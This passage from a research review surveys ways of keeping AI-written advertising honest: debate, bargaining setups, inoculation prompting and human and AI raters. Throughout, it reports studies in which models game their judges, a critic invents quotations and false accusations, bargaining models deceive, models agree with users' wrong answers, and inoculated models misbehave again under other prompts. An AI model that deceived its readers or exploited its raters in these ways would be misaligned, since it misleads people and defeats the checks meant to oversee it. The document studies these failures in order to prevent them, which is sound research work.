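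Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise preferences, showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.

The researchers also had to limit how much the critic wrote, because without a limit it won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though both sides by then relied on bold type, capital letters and bluster. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate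 without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In advertising, a critic that has never seen the phone case would have no such advantage.

Giving models opposing interests doesn't by itself keep them honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargain over a sale in which one side knows more than the other. Training either side for its own gain made it bargain harder and less honestly. Training both sides together didn't fix this, and the lopsided outcome left the parties worse off overall. The less informed side couldn't expose facts it didn't know, and the setup had no judge.

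People may benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the group that read a single advocate, who argued for the truth half the time, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate is significant, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Each experiment had roughly 100 people, so the final 9-point gap between the groups could be due to chance.

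Most of these debates concern questions with a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Rahman et al., 2025) comes nearest to advocacy, using contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change and judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Advertisements also make claims that are matters of taste. A critic can prove that a phone case isn't silicone, but there is no correct answer to whether it is "the best-looking case you'll ever own", and a debate about that would reward whichever side argued better.

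### Asking openly for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training examples so that they openly ask for the bad behaviour the examples contain. The raters and the reward stay the same. A developer whose winning advertisements include invented features would add a line such as "Make up any features that would help to sell this" and remove it after training. The developer hopes the model will have learned to invent features when told to, rather than as a general habit.

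Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest choosing an instruction that makes the model behave badly even before training. In most of their tests, the instructions that drew out the most bad behavior also gave the most protection. An intuitive explanation is that the model has little left to learn from the invented silicone if the instruction already accounts for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented three narrow sets of harmful examples from making a model misbehave more widely.

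One test did use persuasive text. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They picked replies that were both persuasive and abusive, then added instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of the five instructions they tried made the trained model less abusive in ordinary use and, according to the language model that scored it, slightly more persuasive. This is encouraging because the model lost much of its rudeness and stayed persuasive. But rudeness is easy to see in a reply, and the researchers didn't check whether the replies were true.

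They also tested sycophancy, on arithmetic problems. In the training examples the user was always right and the model always agreed, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced this, but small differences in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective.

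A more serious weakness is that the inoculation prompt may only hide the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with an inoculation prompt can still misbehave under other prompts, including harmless ones. A model trained on "Make up any features that would help to sell this" might behave well when asked for a product description but invent features again when asked for "the most persuasive advertisement you can write", which is what customers will ask for.

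*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow this trigger by giving the inoculation prompt only to faulty examples. Clean examples get neutral instructions, unrelated statements or requests for the opposite behaviour. To do this with advertisements, a developer would first have to sort the honest ones from the misleading ones, which requires the same kind of detector as the penalty.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only on models that learn by imitating examples. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning works that way, so repeating their sales experiment with an inoculation prompt would be straightforward. No one seems to have published a test of inoculation on invented product claims.

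### Better-informed raters and AI raters

Giving raters the owner's notes or the phone case itself is the obvious remedy for claims they can't otherwise check. Expertise helps only if it bears on those claims. A veteran copywriter can judge whether an advertisement will sell but knows no more about the case than anyone else.

More raters can help when each of them knows something. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups who read a debate and then combined their judgments by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method they tried. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the reverse. Adding votes also doesn't help when all the raters lack the same fact. If seven shoppers all assume that phone cases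 are silicone, their vote will reflect that assumption whether or not it is true.

AI raters are cheaper and can check every draft against the notes. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, introduced by Anthropic in 2022, in which a language model compares responses according to written principles. One principle for advertisements might be to reject any claim about a feature that the notes don't support. Shapira and colleagues see their theory as an argument for such feedback, since explicit rules needn't inherit annotators' preference for agreement.

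But AI raters have weaknesses too, including a susceptibility to rhetoric. Before any training, Arnesen and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader was right only half the time. They had to retrain the judge on human judgments to make it less easily persuaded. In the mathematics experiment without a critic, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to exploit the judge, which came to accept unjustified steps.

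An opposing argument doesn't always help an AI judge either. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. A developer would therefore have to test each judge on the kind of text it will assess. Baidu's checker has an easier task than these judges because it looks for support in a document and doesn't have to decide which side argued better.

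### Where researchers have tried each remedy

Few of these remedies have been tested on persuasive writing, and none of the tests measured what real readers of a finished advertisement believed about the product. The human study of RLHS comes closest, but its participants were asking a shopping assistant direct questions.

| Change | Tests on marketing, advice or advocacy | Tests on other tasks |
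|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the outcome | Shopping with simulated customers and with people; simulated restaurant and course advice | General benchmarks of truthfulness |
| Penalty for misleading tactics | Prosecution speeches to a simulated juror | Agreement with users' mistakes |
| Reward for accuracy | Baidu's search advertisements | Long factual answers |
| Opponent | Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate | Reading comprehension, mathematics, science and technology |
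| Inoculation prompting | Persuasive forum replies, but only against abuse | Code, restaurant reviews, arithmetic |
| Informed human raters | No direct comparison with uninformed raters | No direct comparison in training |
| AI raters with written rules | Baidu's consistency checker | Mathematics |
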